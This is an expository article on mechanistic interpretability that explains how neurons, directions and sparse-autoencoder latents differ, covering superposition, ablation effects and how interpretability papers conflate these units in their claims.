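# Neurons, directions and dictionary latents in interpretability claims

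## What are neurons, directions and dictionary latents?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the parts inside it. In a language model, researchers study the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) of its input. They link something in those lists to a concept, a property that people can name, such as plural number, positive sentiment or Arabic script. A typical finding has the form "this unit represents plural number, and without it the model gets its verbs wrong".

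The unit in an interpretability claim may be a neuron, a direction or a dictionary latent. A neuron is one entry in a network's list of activations, and a direction is a weighted combination of the entries. A dictionary latent is a hidden unit of a separate network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers train afterwards on the first network's activations. Papers commonly call all three "features", and evidence about one then gets reported as a finding about another. The word is more useful in a narrower sense, for the unit that the model itself is supposed to compute with. Even that sense is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and leaned towards one without committing to it. Researchers therefore need to show case by case whether a given neuron, direction or latent is a feature.

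### The residual stream and the MLP block

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector per token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each block reads from the stream through a linear map (a matrix multiplication) and writes back through another.

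The MLP block first multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, the up-projection, to produce a longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix, the down-projection, brings the result back to the width of the stream. The MLP's neurons are the entries between the nonlinearity and the down-projection. One block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. This is one reason to suspect that the stream has more units worth finding than coordinates.

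### The three units in symbols

Write h for the activation vector at one place in the model, on one token. The differences between the units already show when h has only two entries. Suppose that a model stores three features there, along the unit vectors

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866),

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and practice, work through this arrangement, and it is the best one for three equally important and equally rare features in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, h is (1, 0). When only feature 2 is active, h is (−0.5, 0.866).

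A **neuron** is one coordinate, hₖ. Neuron 1 takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 when features 1, 2 and 3, respectively, are active alone. A plain ReLU can't output negative values, but many recent models, including Llama 3, multiply the nonlinearity's output by a second linear function of the stream, so their neurons can take either sign. The researcher chooses only the index k.

**Direction.** A direction is a vector d of length 1 in the same space as the activation h. The value of h on that direction is the projection d·h, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. In the example, direction 2 takes the values −0.5, 1 and −0.5 for the three features. Every neuron defines a direction, the vector eₖ with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Almost no direction corresponds to a single neuron, since a layer with 512 neurons has only 512 such vectors among infinitely many directions.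 A researcher has to obtain a direction by some method, such as taking the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman" or using the weights of a classifier.

**Latent.** An SAE learns a whole dictionary of directions at once, together with a rule for deciding which of them to use on each input. Its encoder computes the latents' values z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

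z = f(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b and c are learned offsets, f is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and the dᵢ are the columns of the decoder matrix, each of length 1. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one input. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild.

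*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this recipe to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Later designs mostly change f. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes designs such as TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each input, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold.

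For the triangle, the right dictionary has three ReLU latents with no offsets, and latent i uses dᵢ as both its encoder and decoder vector. Latent 2 then takes the values 0, 1 and 0 for features 1, 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 each have a projection of −0.5 on d₂, which the ReLU sets to 0.

A latent generally has two vectors and a threshold, so it is not the same as its decoder column, though equating them causes little trouble in this example. Row wᵢ of the encoder matrix determines when the latent is active and how strongly. Decoder column dᵢ determines what the latent adds to the reconstructed activation. Under a ReLU, the latent's value stays at zero until wᵢ·(h − b) exceeds −cᵢ. In a TopK SAE, the value also depends on how the latent compares with the others, so a single projection does not determine it.

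A latent's encoder and decoder vectors differ a good deal in practice. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text (binary data written out in letters and digits) whose decoder vectors were similar but whose encoder vectors were less alike. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work and commented on it in the same publication, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two, where 1 means they point the same way. His explanation is that the encoder has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder has to match the feature's direction.

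The best vector for detecting a feature can differ from the vector along which the feature lies. Suppose one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.8, 0.6). Projecting onto (1, 0) gives 0.8 when only the second feature is present, which is a large false positive. The vector (1, −1.33) detects the first feature better, because it gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, but its cosine similarity with (1, 0) is only 0.6. An experimenter who reports "the direction" of a latent therefore needs to say which of the two vectors it is.

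The zeros need care as well. A projection gives some number for nearly every input, while a latent is silent on most of them, and silence is easy to read as absence. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against this reading: a concept may be spread over several latents, or a more specialised latent may carry it on some inputs. (A second SAE trained on the same activations may also divide them up differently.)

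### Which coordinates deserve the name neuron

The coordinates of an activation vector are not always meaningful. If we rotate the vector and build the opposite rotation into every weight matrix that reads it, and the model still computes the same function, then the original axes were arbitrary. In some cases, part of the architecture makes such a rotation change the function, usually a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for its coordinates.

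The triangle shows how a ReLU breaks the symmetry. Applied to each entry, the ReLU leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (−0.5, 0.866), a vector of the same length rotated by 120°, into (0, 0.866). The axes matter because the result depends on where the vector lies relative to them. The same is true of MLP activations before the down-projection. No such function is applied after the down-projection, so the coordinates of the MLP's output are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream it is added to. In the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves even call the word "neuron" meaningless for the dimensions of a basis that is not privileged in this way.

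The distinction between MLP activations and coordinates of the MLP output affects experimental results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that suffice for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They fixed all units outside the set at their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. They needed about a hundred times fewer units with MLP activations than with output coordinates. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the output coordinates as their neuron baseline, although these are hardly neurons.

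A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. In Nanda's replication, which used the MLP of another one-layer model, only 4% of the SAE's decoder vectors were well described by a single neuron each. Another 4% took between two and ten neurons to describe, and the remaining 92% were spread densely over the layer. His statistics still showed that the neuron basis was privileged.

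The residual stream of a trained model mostly lacks a privileged basis, but not entirely. In theory it should have none, because every block reads and writes it through linear maps that could absorb a rotation. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual stream coordinates and found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features lay along random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell almost exactly to 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

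Their experiments ruled out layer normalisation as the cause and made numerical precision an unlikely one. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update separately and so treats the axes as special during training. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, as it found no privileged basis in the residual stream of models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. The model also does not seem to depend on these axes, since performance was essentially the same when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah inserted fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks throughout training. Extreme values in a residual stream coordinate may therefore be a by-product of the optimiser, so they are weak evidence that the coordinate is a unit of the computation.

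### Polysemanticity and superposition

Even where neurons form a privileged basis, many are hard to label. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, whatever the cause.

Superposition is one proposed cause. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The triangle is an example, because its three vectors lie in a plane and cannot all be perpendicular. Each pair has an inner product of −0.5. Neuron 2 has a value of 0.866 for feature 2 and −0.866 for feature 3, and neither neuron responds to only one feature.

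Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's direction, and a single decoder must be able to recover the value of every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. Without the decoder requirement, any set of overlapping vectors would count.

The triangle meets both conditions as long as features are rarely active together. When only one feature is active, the ReLU readout is exact at any strength, because the interference on the other two latents is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active at value 1, h is (0.5, 0.866), and latents 1 and 2 each read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are equally active, h is (0, 0), the same vector as when no features are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

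Training can produce such a lossy arrangement because, when features are rarely active, sharing a dimension causes less error than leaving a feature out. If a model has one dimension for two features, each independently active with probability p, storing only the first gives an expected squared error of p, because the second is lost whenever it occurs. Storing them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, and reading them with two ReLUs causes an error only when both occur together, for a total expected error of 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

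Two features can share a dimension this way only if the readout is nonlinear. The best linear readout of that dimension explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, so a poor score from a linear classifier doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small ReLU networks trained to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were almost always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparser, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. With five equally important sparse features, the directions formed a regular pentagon. These experiments show that superposition can happen and under what conditions, but Elhage and colleagues were unsure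 how much carries over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons are poor evidence for superposition because they have several other possible causes. The simplest is a rotation of the features relative to the neurons. If two features each align exactly with a neuron and both are then rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still perpendicular and don't interfere. Reversing the rotation recovers them perfectly. Rotation can't undo superposition, because two axes can't separate three features at any angle. This is the main argument for a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions.

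Training can also leave features mixed in networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Lecomte and co-workers in which random initial weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a pressure towards sparse activity then kept those features on that neuron.

A polysemantic neuron can even give a lower loss than one that fires for a single feature. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on–off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Nothing overlaps in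 this example, because there is only one neuron. They came to it after training models so that neurons mostly fired one at a time and finding that the models still had polysemantic neurons.

Some of the apparent mixing of concepts also comes from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined the effect of test inputs that contain words with several meanings, such as "bank". Among the neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form and did not involve a different concept. A neuron that tracks a word's spelling appears polysemantic when it is tested as if it tracked meanings. SAEs have the same problem. In GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active latents in a layer failed to separate senses of the same word.

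Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Superposition remains the usual working hypothesis, but the evidence for it in large models is still indirect.

### What removing each unit does

Researchers use a few operations to test claims about units. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict a concept from activations. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero, an average or some other reference value. Activation patching replaces part or all of an activation with its value from a run on another input. Steering adds a vector to the activations, or fixes a latent at a chosen value, to change the model's behaviour.

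Ablation brings out the difference between the three units most clearly, since each version of it subtracts a multiple of some unit vector from h:

- zeroing neuron k gives h − hₖeₖ
- projecting out direction d gives h − (d·h)d
- ablating latent i gives h − zᵢdᵢ

The last formula is the one that Bricken and colleagues used. It leaves the reconstruction error in the activation, whereas replacing h with an edited reconstruction would remove the error too and mix up two effects. In the triangle, the operations give these results:

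| Active features | Operation | New h | Latents 1, 2, 3 after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only, h = (1, 0) | Zero neuron 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| | Project out direction 2 | (0.75, 0.433) | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| | Ablate latent 2 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 only, h = (−0.5, 0.866) | Zero neuron 1 | (0, 0.866) | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| | Project out direction 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| | Ablate latent 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
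| 1 and 2, h = (0.5, 0.866) | Zero neuron 1 | (0, 0.866) | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| | Project out direction 2 | (0.75, 0.433) | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| | Ablate latent 2 | (0.75, 0.433) | 0.75, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, h is (1, 0), and an operation that removed only feature 2 would leave h unchanged. Ablating latent 2 has no effect on h, because the latent is already at zero. Projecting out direction 2, however, moves h to (0.75, 0.433) and reduces feature 1's reading by a quarter. This happens because (1, 0) has a projection of −0.5 on direction 2, which the operation removes even though feature 2 did not produce it. An experimenter who saw the model's output change could easily conclude that the model had been using feature 2.

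Zeroing a neuron causes the same kind of damage. With only feature 2 active, zeroing neuron 1 cuts latent 2 from 1 to 0.75. This happens even though neuron 1 looks like a good candidate for "the feature 1 neuron", since it is positive for feature 1 alone and zeroing it erases feature 1 completely. If a feature lies along a unit vector v, removing its component along a unit vector u multiplies the feature's reading by 1 − (u·v)², and u·v is −0.5 for both losses. Only features perpendicular to u are unaffected. Elhage and colleagues also note that under superposition one cannot simply remove a direction, even one known to belong to a feature.

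The three operations therefore test different things. Zeroing neuron 1 tests whether later computation depends on that coordinate, whichever features contribute to its value. Projecting out direction 2 tests whether later computation depends on h's component along that direction, including any part that other features contribute. Ablating latent 2 tests whether later computation depends on the value this dictionary assigns to latent 2 on this input. If that value is already zero, ablation changes nothing and the test is uninformative.

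When latent 2 is active in this example, ablating it is the same as projecting out its direction, because the encoder and decoder vectors are equal and there are no offsets. In the SAE that Nanda examined, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so zᵢ and dᵢ·h will generally differ even when the latent is active.

Ablating a latent and projecting out its direction can give the same wrong result. When features 1 and 2 are both active at value 1, feature 2 adds d₂ to the activation, so removing it should leave (1, 0). But latent 2 has a value of only 0.5 because of interference from feature 1, so ablating it subtracts half of d₂ and leaves (0.75, 0.433). Projecting out the direction gives the same vector. Ablating the right latent therefore fails to remove the feature cleanly, even though the dictionary's directions are exactly right.

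## How does a claim about one unit become a claim about another?

A claim about one unit often becomes a claim about another because the word "feature" can refer to either. Researchers first used it mostly for what single neurons respond to, later for directions, and now mostly for dictionary latents, but the older uses remain. Someone who reads that a model "has a plural feature" can't tell from the wording whether the researchers tested a neuron, a direction or a dictionary latent.

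### How "feature" changed its meaning

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four things that the field calls a feature: an individual neuron, a linear direction, a latent in an SAE's dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that researchers use to explain a behaviour). A circuit component is more of a role than a separate kind of object, since it can be a neuron or a latent. They think "feature" most often means a dictionary latent today. They define a feature purely geometrically, as any subspace of a representation, and experiments have to show whether it means anything.

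*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, calls features the fundamental unit of neural networks and says they correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. Its main examples, however, are single neurons, including a family that detects curves at different angles and a neuron that detects dog heads in any pose. These examples fit the definition because every neuron defines a direction, but evidence about neurons doesn't show that the same is true of directions in general.

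In 2022, Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. On that definition, a direction in a particular model represents a feature but is not itself one. A year later, Bricken and colleagues used "feature" for the directions themselves. They called the encoder's output the "feature activation" and the decoder column the "feature direction", so the word covers both vectors of a latent. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), used the word for the smaller units into which researchers divide a network to study it.

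### The "strong feature hypothesis"

The step from neurons to dictionaries relied on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. This hypothesis later turned out to contain several claims, and Chris Olah admitted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his team's earlier definition had conflated two of them. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning that the vectors of two features add when both are present and a longer vector represents a more intense feature.

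Features can behave linearly without being one-dimensional. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular representations in language models, and moving the hidden state along a circle changed the model's output predictably. Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to features like these with little change, but that a failure of linear behaviour would reopen a great many questions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish features that a model embeds linearly from features that a linear readout can recover. For example, the triangle's three features are embedded linearly, but recovering them exactly requires a ReLU.

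*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, points out a different ambiguity. The claim that networks represent features as directions can be weak, covering some or many features, or strong, covering all or nearly all of them. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good, but that more examples do little to support the strong one. Much SAE work also assumes that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If that assumption and the strong version both hold, a large enough catalogue of latents completely describes the model. Some safety proposals depend on this, because they would have researchers list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe.

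The disagreement matters most when people interpret gaps in a catalogue. Olah noted that an SAE with 13 million latents had found some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model, Claude, also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Smith argues that this kind of inference works only if a model can't contain information without a direction dedicated to it. A chess program might move its knights correctly using a collection of circuits and heuristics, without a direction for the rule about knights. A direction may also act like a loop counter in a program, which matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

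*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the related doubt that a "bag of features" may be too simple a picture of what a network stores, since most computer programs contain data structures far more complex than a set. These arguments are mostly about what could be true, and Smith, who worked on SAEs at the time, thought SAEs could be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. But the arguments are reason enough not to conclude that a model consists of features just because we found many features in it.

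### Latents reported as neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for MLP neurons that predict hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. As a precedent, it cites two case studies with SAEs, which it describes as connecting hallucinations to "specific neuron activations". But the units in those studies were dictionary units. One of the studies, by Lindsey and co-workers, used the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which works on a "replacement model" where the MLPs are replaced by a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to imitate them. A unit of such a dictionary can depend on a great many of the original model's neurons, so its link to hallucination is no evidence that a few neurons would show the same link. *H-Neurons* does go on to test neurons directly, so its results don't depend on the precedent, but the precedent is weaker than the paper makes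 it sound.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as a component of a transformer layer's hidden state. They then label a plot "Neuron 12784 SAE_16k", which can't be a neuron in that sense because the hidden state of the model, Gemma-2-2B, has only 2,304 components. They also describe the idea behind SAEs as forcing the model to use fewer neurons at a time, but training an SAE makes only the dictionary's own units sparse and doesn't change the model.

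Fereidouni and colleagues score from 0 to 1 how well a unit's activations separate different concepts. On a dataset with 14 classes, the average was 0.405 for the base model, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. If the base model's hidden state is the residual stream, its axes are largely arbitrary, and their low score is little evidence about MLP neurons. The shared word "neuron" hides this by making the result look like a comparison between ordinary neurons and better ones. The score also gives a unit the full 1 whenever all its activations belong to a single class, which is easier for a latent that rarely fires than for a coordinate that is non-zero on nearly every input.

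A latent can fairly be called a neuron, because it is literally a neuron of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues write about resampling "dead neurons" when they mean latents that have stopped firing. The hidden layer of an SAE with a ReLU also has a privileged basis, which Elhage and colleagues require of neurons. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe their transcoder as a wider MLP "with sparsely activating neurons", which makes it clear that the neurons belong to the transcoder. The word becomes confusing when a sentence doesn't say which network the neuron belongs to.

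### Five inferences and the premises they need

Better wording would not remove every slip, because some are steps in an argument. The five inferences below each start from a sound observation and need a further premise. The premise may well be true, but the observation doesn't establish it. (The examples are invented.)

Suppose the twenty texts that activate neuron 3,041 most strongly all mention French towns. Concluding that the neuron detects French towns assumes that its weaker activations also fall on French towns and that it fires on most French towns.

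Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors using much more than the images that activated them most. They also looked at images that activated the neurons only moderately, drew synthetic curves, rotated images until a neighbouring detector responded instead, traced the weights into and out of the neurons, and set weights by hand to rebuild the detector. They still allowed that some rare second stimulus might also activate the neurons.

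Latents need the same checks. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish specificity, the chance that the concept is present when a latent fires, from sensitivity, the chance that the latent fires when the concept is present. The examples that activate a latent most strongly are evidence only about its specificity. To measure sensitivity, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for concepts it had earlier matched to particular latents. The latents did not fit their labels perfectly, and there was some evidence that several latents together covered a broad topic.

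Showing that information can be decoded from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model uses it. For example, a classifier might tell from layer 12 whether the writer is British, but concluding that the model uses nationality to choose its spelling requires the premise that later layers use the information the classifier found. Joshi and colleagues describe activations that accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. The prediction could be just as accurate if an earlier layer encoded some other concept that influenced both the activations and the refusal. In that case, the model may never use the signal the classifier picked up.

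**From what activates a latent to what its decoder does.** A latent's effect on later layers may not match the condition under which it fires. A latent that fires on insults could push the model towards an apology, so its firing on insults doesn't show that adding its decoder direction will make the model insulting. The usual training rules don't prevent this mismatch, because the SAE learns to rebuild activations and gets no information about their effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat an interpretable downstream effect as a separate requirement and check it separately.

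**From a latent in one dictionary to a feature of the model.** The inference "Our SAE has a latent for red circles, so the model has a red-circle feature" assumes that the latent reflects how the model divides up its inputs rather than how the dictionary does. Smith imagines a model that stores three colours and three shapes along six directions. A large SAE could learn nine latents for it, one for each combination, all easy to interpret.

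The sparsity penalty can even favour combining two features in one latent. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and "red" and "circle" are both present with value 1, so the activation has length √2. If the penalty is on the sum of the latents' values, that sum is 2 with two separate latents but about 1.41 with a single red-circle latent, which rebuilds the activation equally well.

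**From a unit that changes the behaviour to the unit responsible.** The claim "The model stops rhyming when we zero neuron 77, so neuron 77 is responsible for rhyme" assumes that comparable interventions on other units would not have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues make this point about circuits. A search that finds one subnetwork with the right effect shows that such a subnetwork exists, but redundant pathways may provide others, and the one the search returns can depend on its starting point. They suggest treating the result only as a way to intervene on the behaviour until someone has ruled out the alternatives.

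### How often papers state the premise

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state premises of this kind, which they call identification assumptions. The term comes from econometrics and refers to the conditions under which a measured effect can be attributed to the claimed cause. Lin and Liu object that papers report a validation metric, such as the size of an ablation effect, instead of stating the assumptions.

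Lin and Liu began with ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction (matching a network's internals to a simpler causal model), activation patching and probing. One person coded all ten. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None contained what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test. Five used a validation metric as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three did so with caveats, and the two that separated them were critiques of interpretability methods.

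Two coders then went through 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to the assumptions. They judged that 19 papers used a metric in place of the assumptions when disagreements were resolved in the paper's favour, and 26 when they were resolved against it. The 19 include all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think earlier work on the failures of patching has made its users more careful.

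Lin and Liu acknowledge that these counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in the field, because they chose the ten papers deliberately. Agreement between the two coders was also low on some items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 on the use of metrics and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

A bigger problem is that the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust finding that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions, but an abstract would seldom mention such a section. Only the ten-paper audit looked at main texts, and its readings are open to dispute too. Lin and Liu write that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, but the model was a one-layer transformer. They also fault Bricken and colleagues for silently assuming that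 an SAE recovers the model's true features, but Bricken and colleagues explicitly declined to take a side on that question.

A pilot study of wording by Joshi and colleagues got a compatible result. They compared 185 claims from 50 papers with the strongest kind of causal claim that each method could support. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could be read as a stronger claim than the method supported, for example when a paper said that a model "encodes" something based on a probe. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" count only as names. Language models did most of the coding of claims, with limited human checking. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

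### When loose vocabulary does harm

Young fields often use words they can't yet define, and there is a good case for letting them. Elhage and colleagues thought it important not to define "feature" too early, and cited the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos on how much research gains from rethinking its definitions. The linear representation hypothesis supports their view. Its first wording was muddled, but it led to experiments, and when multidimensional features were found, Olah could revise the definition without discarding most of the earlier work. A strict rule in 2022 that features are one-dimensional might have made circular features harder to recognise. Lin and Liu also concede that requiring papers to state their assumptions could produce boilerplate.

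This defence applies to researchers who know which unit they measured and say so somewhere in the paper. It is weaker for readers who see only the abstract, or who treat a result about one unit as grounds for acting on another. For example, an engineer who reads that SAE studies found hallucination "neurons" may suppress MLP neurons, which those studies never tested.

The damage the vocabulary does also depends on what people want from the result. Smith distinguishes finding an example of something worrying from guaranteeing that nothing worrying is there. Finding a latent that fires when a model is planning to deceive is useful whether or not the latent is the model's own unit. But concluding that a model is safe because no "deception feature" is active assumes that the strong feature hypothesis is true, that the dictionary has found the right latent, and that this latent fires whenever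 it should.

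## When is a single neuron a sound unit of explanation?

The neuron is the only one of the three units that comes with the model, so researchers don't have to train a classifier or a dictionary to get one, and there is no reconstruction error. Much of interpretability would be easier if single neurons had clear meanings and clear effects. For about a decade, most of the published evidence seemed to show that they don't. Some of that evidence is good, but several well-known studies tested coordinates that are not neurons in the sense used here, or looked for an effect where a specialised neuron would show almost none.

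### Do neurons look more meaningful than random directions?

Researchers usually interpreted a neuron in an image classifier by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they shared. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied the same procedure to random directions. For neuron k, they took the held-out images with the highest activation hₖ. For a random vector v, they took those with the highest v·h, where h is the vector of activations in the layer. They tested a network that classifies handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a neuron. They concluded that the semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

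They made the comparison by eye, without a score, and it covered only the few images at the far end of each direction. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that such extreme examples can establish little. The team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early transformer, and looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. The pattern in those sentences could change with the collection. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs mean, those from Wikipedia described events introduced by a date, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

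Random directions produced the same illusion. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of 25 neurons and 82% of 33 random directions, but in only 14% of sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbourhood furthest along a direction changes with the collection.

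The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not MLP activations. Little distinguishes these coordinates from other directions, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random ones. The study is therefore weak evidence against MLP neurons as units of explanation. Its warning about top examples applies to anything that gives one number per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit this way, so the term also covers directions and latents.

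When researchers scored the match, neurons in image networks matched visual concepts better than random directions did. *Network Dissection* (2017) describes a test in which they randomly rotated AlexNet's activations and counted how many distinct visual concepts matched some coordinate before and after. A rotation loses no information, so the count should hardly change if most directions are equally meaningful. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that the count fell significantly in both networks tested. Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion was therefore too strong, at least for those networks.

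### Are selective units important?

A unit can have a clear meaning without mattering to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked whether the two go together in three image classifiers. In the two convolutional networks their units were feature maps, each of which applies one filter at every position in the image. They gave each unit a selectivity index,

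selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean on all other classes. The index is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if its average is the same for every class.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's test loss increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a larger ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that interpreting networks through their most selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for whole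 classes and not for simpler features.

Overall loss is a poor measure of a specialised unit's effect. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

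Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but they found that removing more selective units did more damage to the class each unit affected most. Looking only at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since some class will come out worst by chance. But chance doesn't explain which classes were affected. For example, removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

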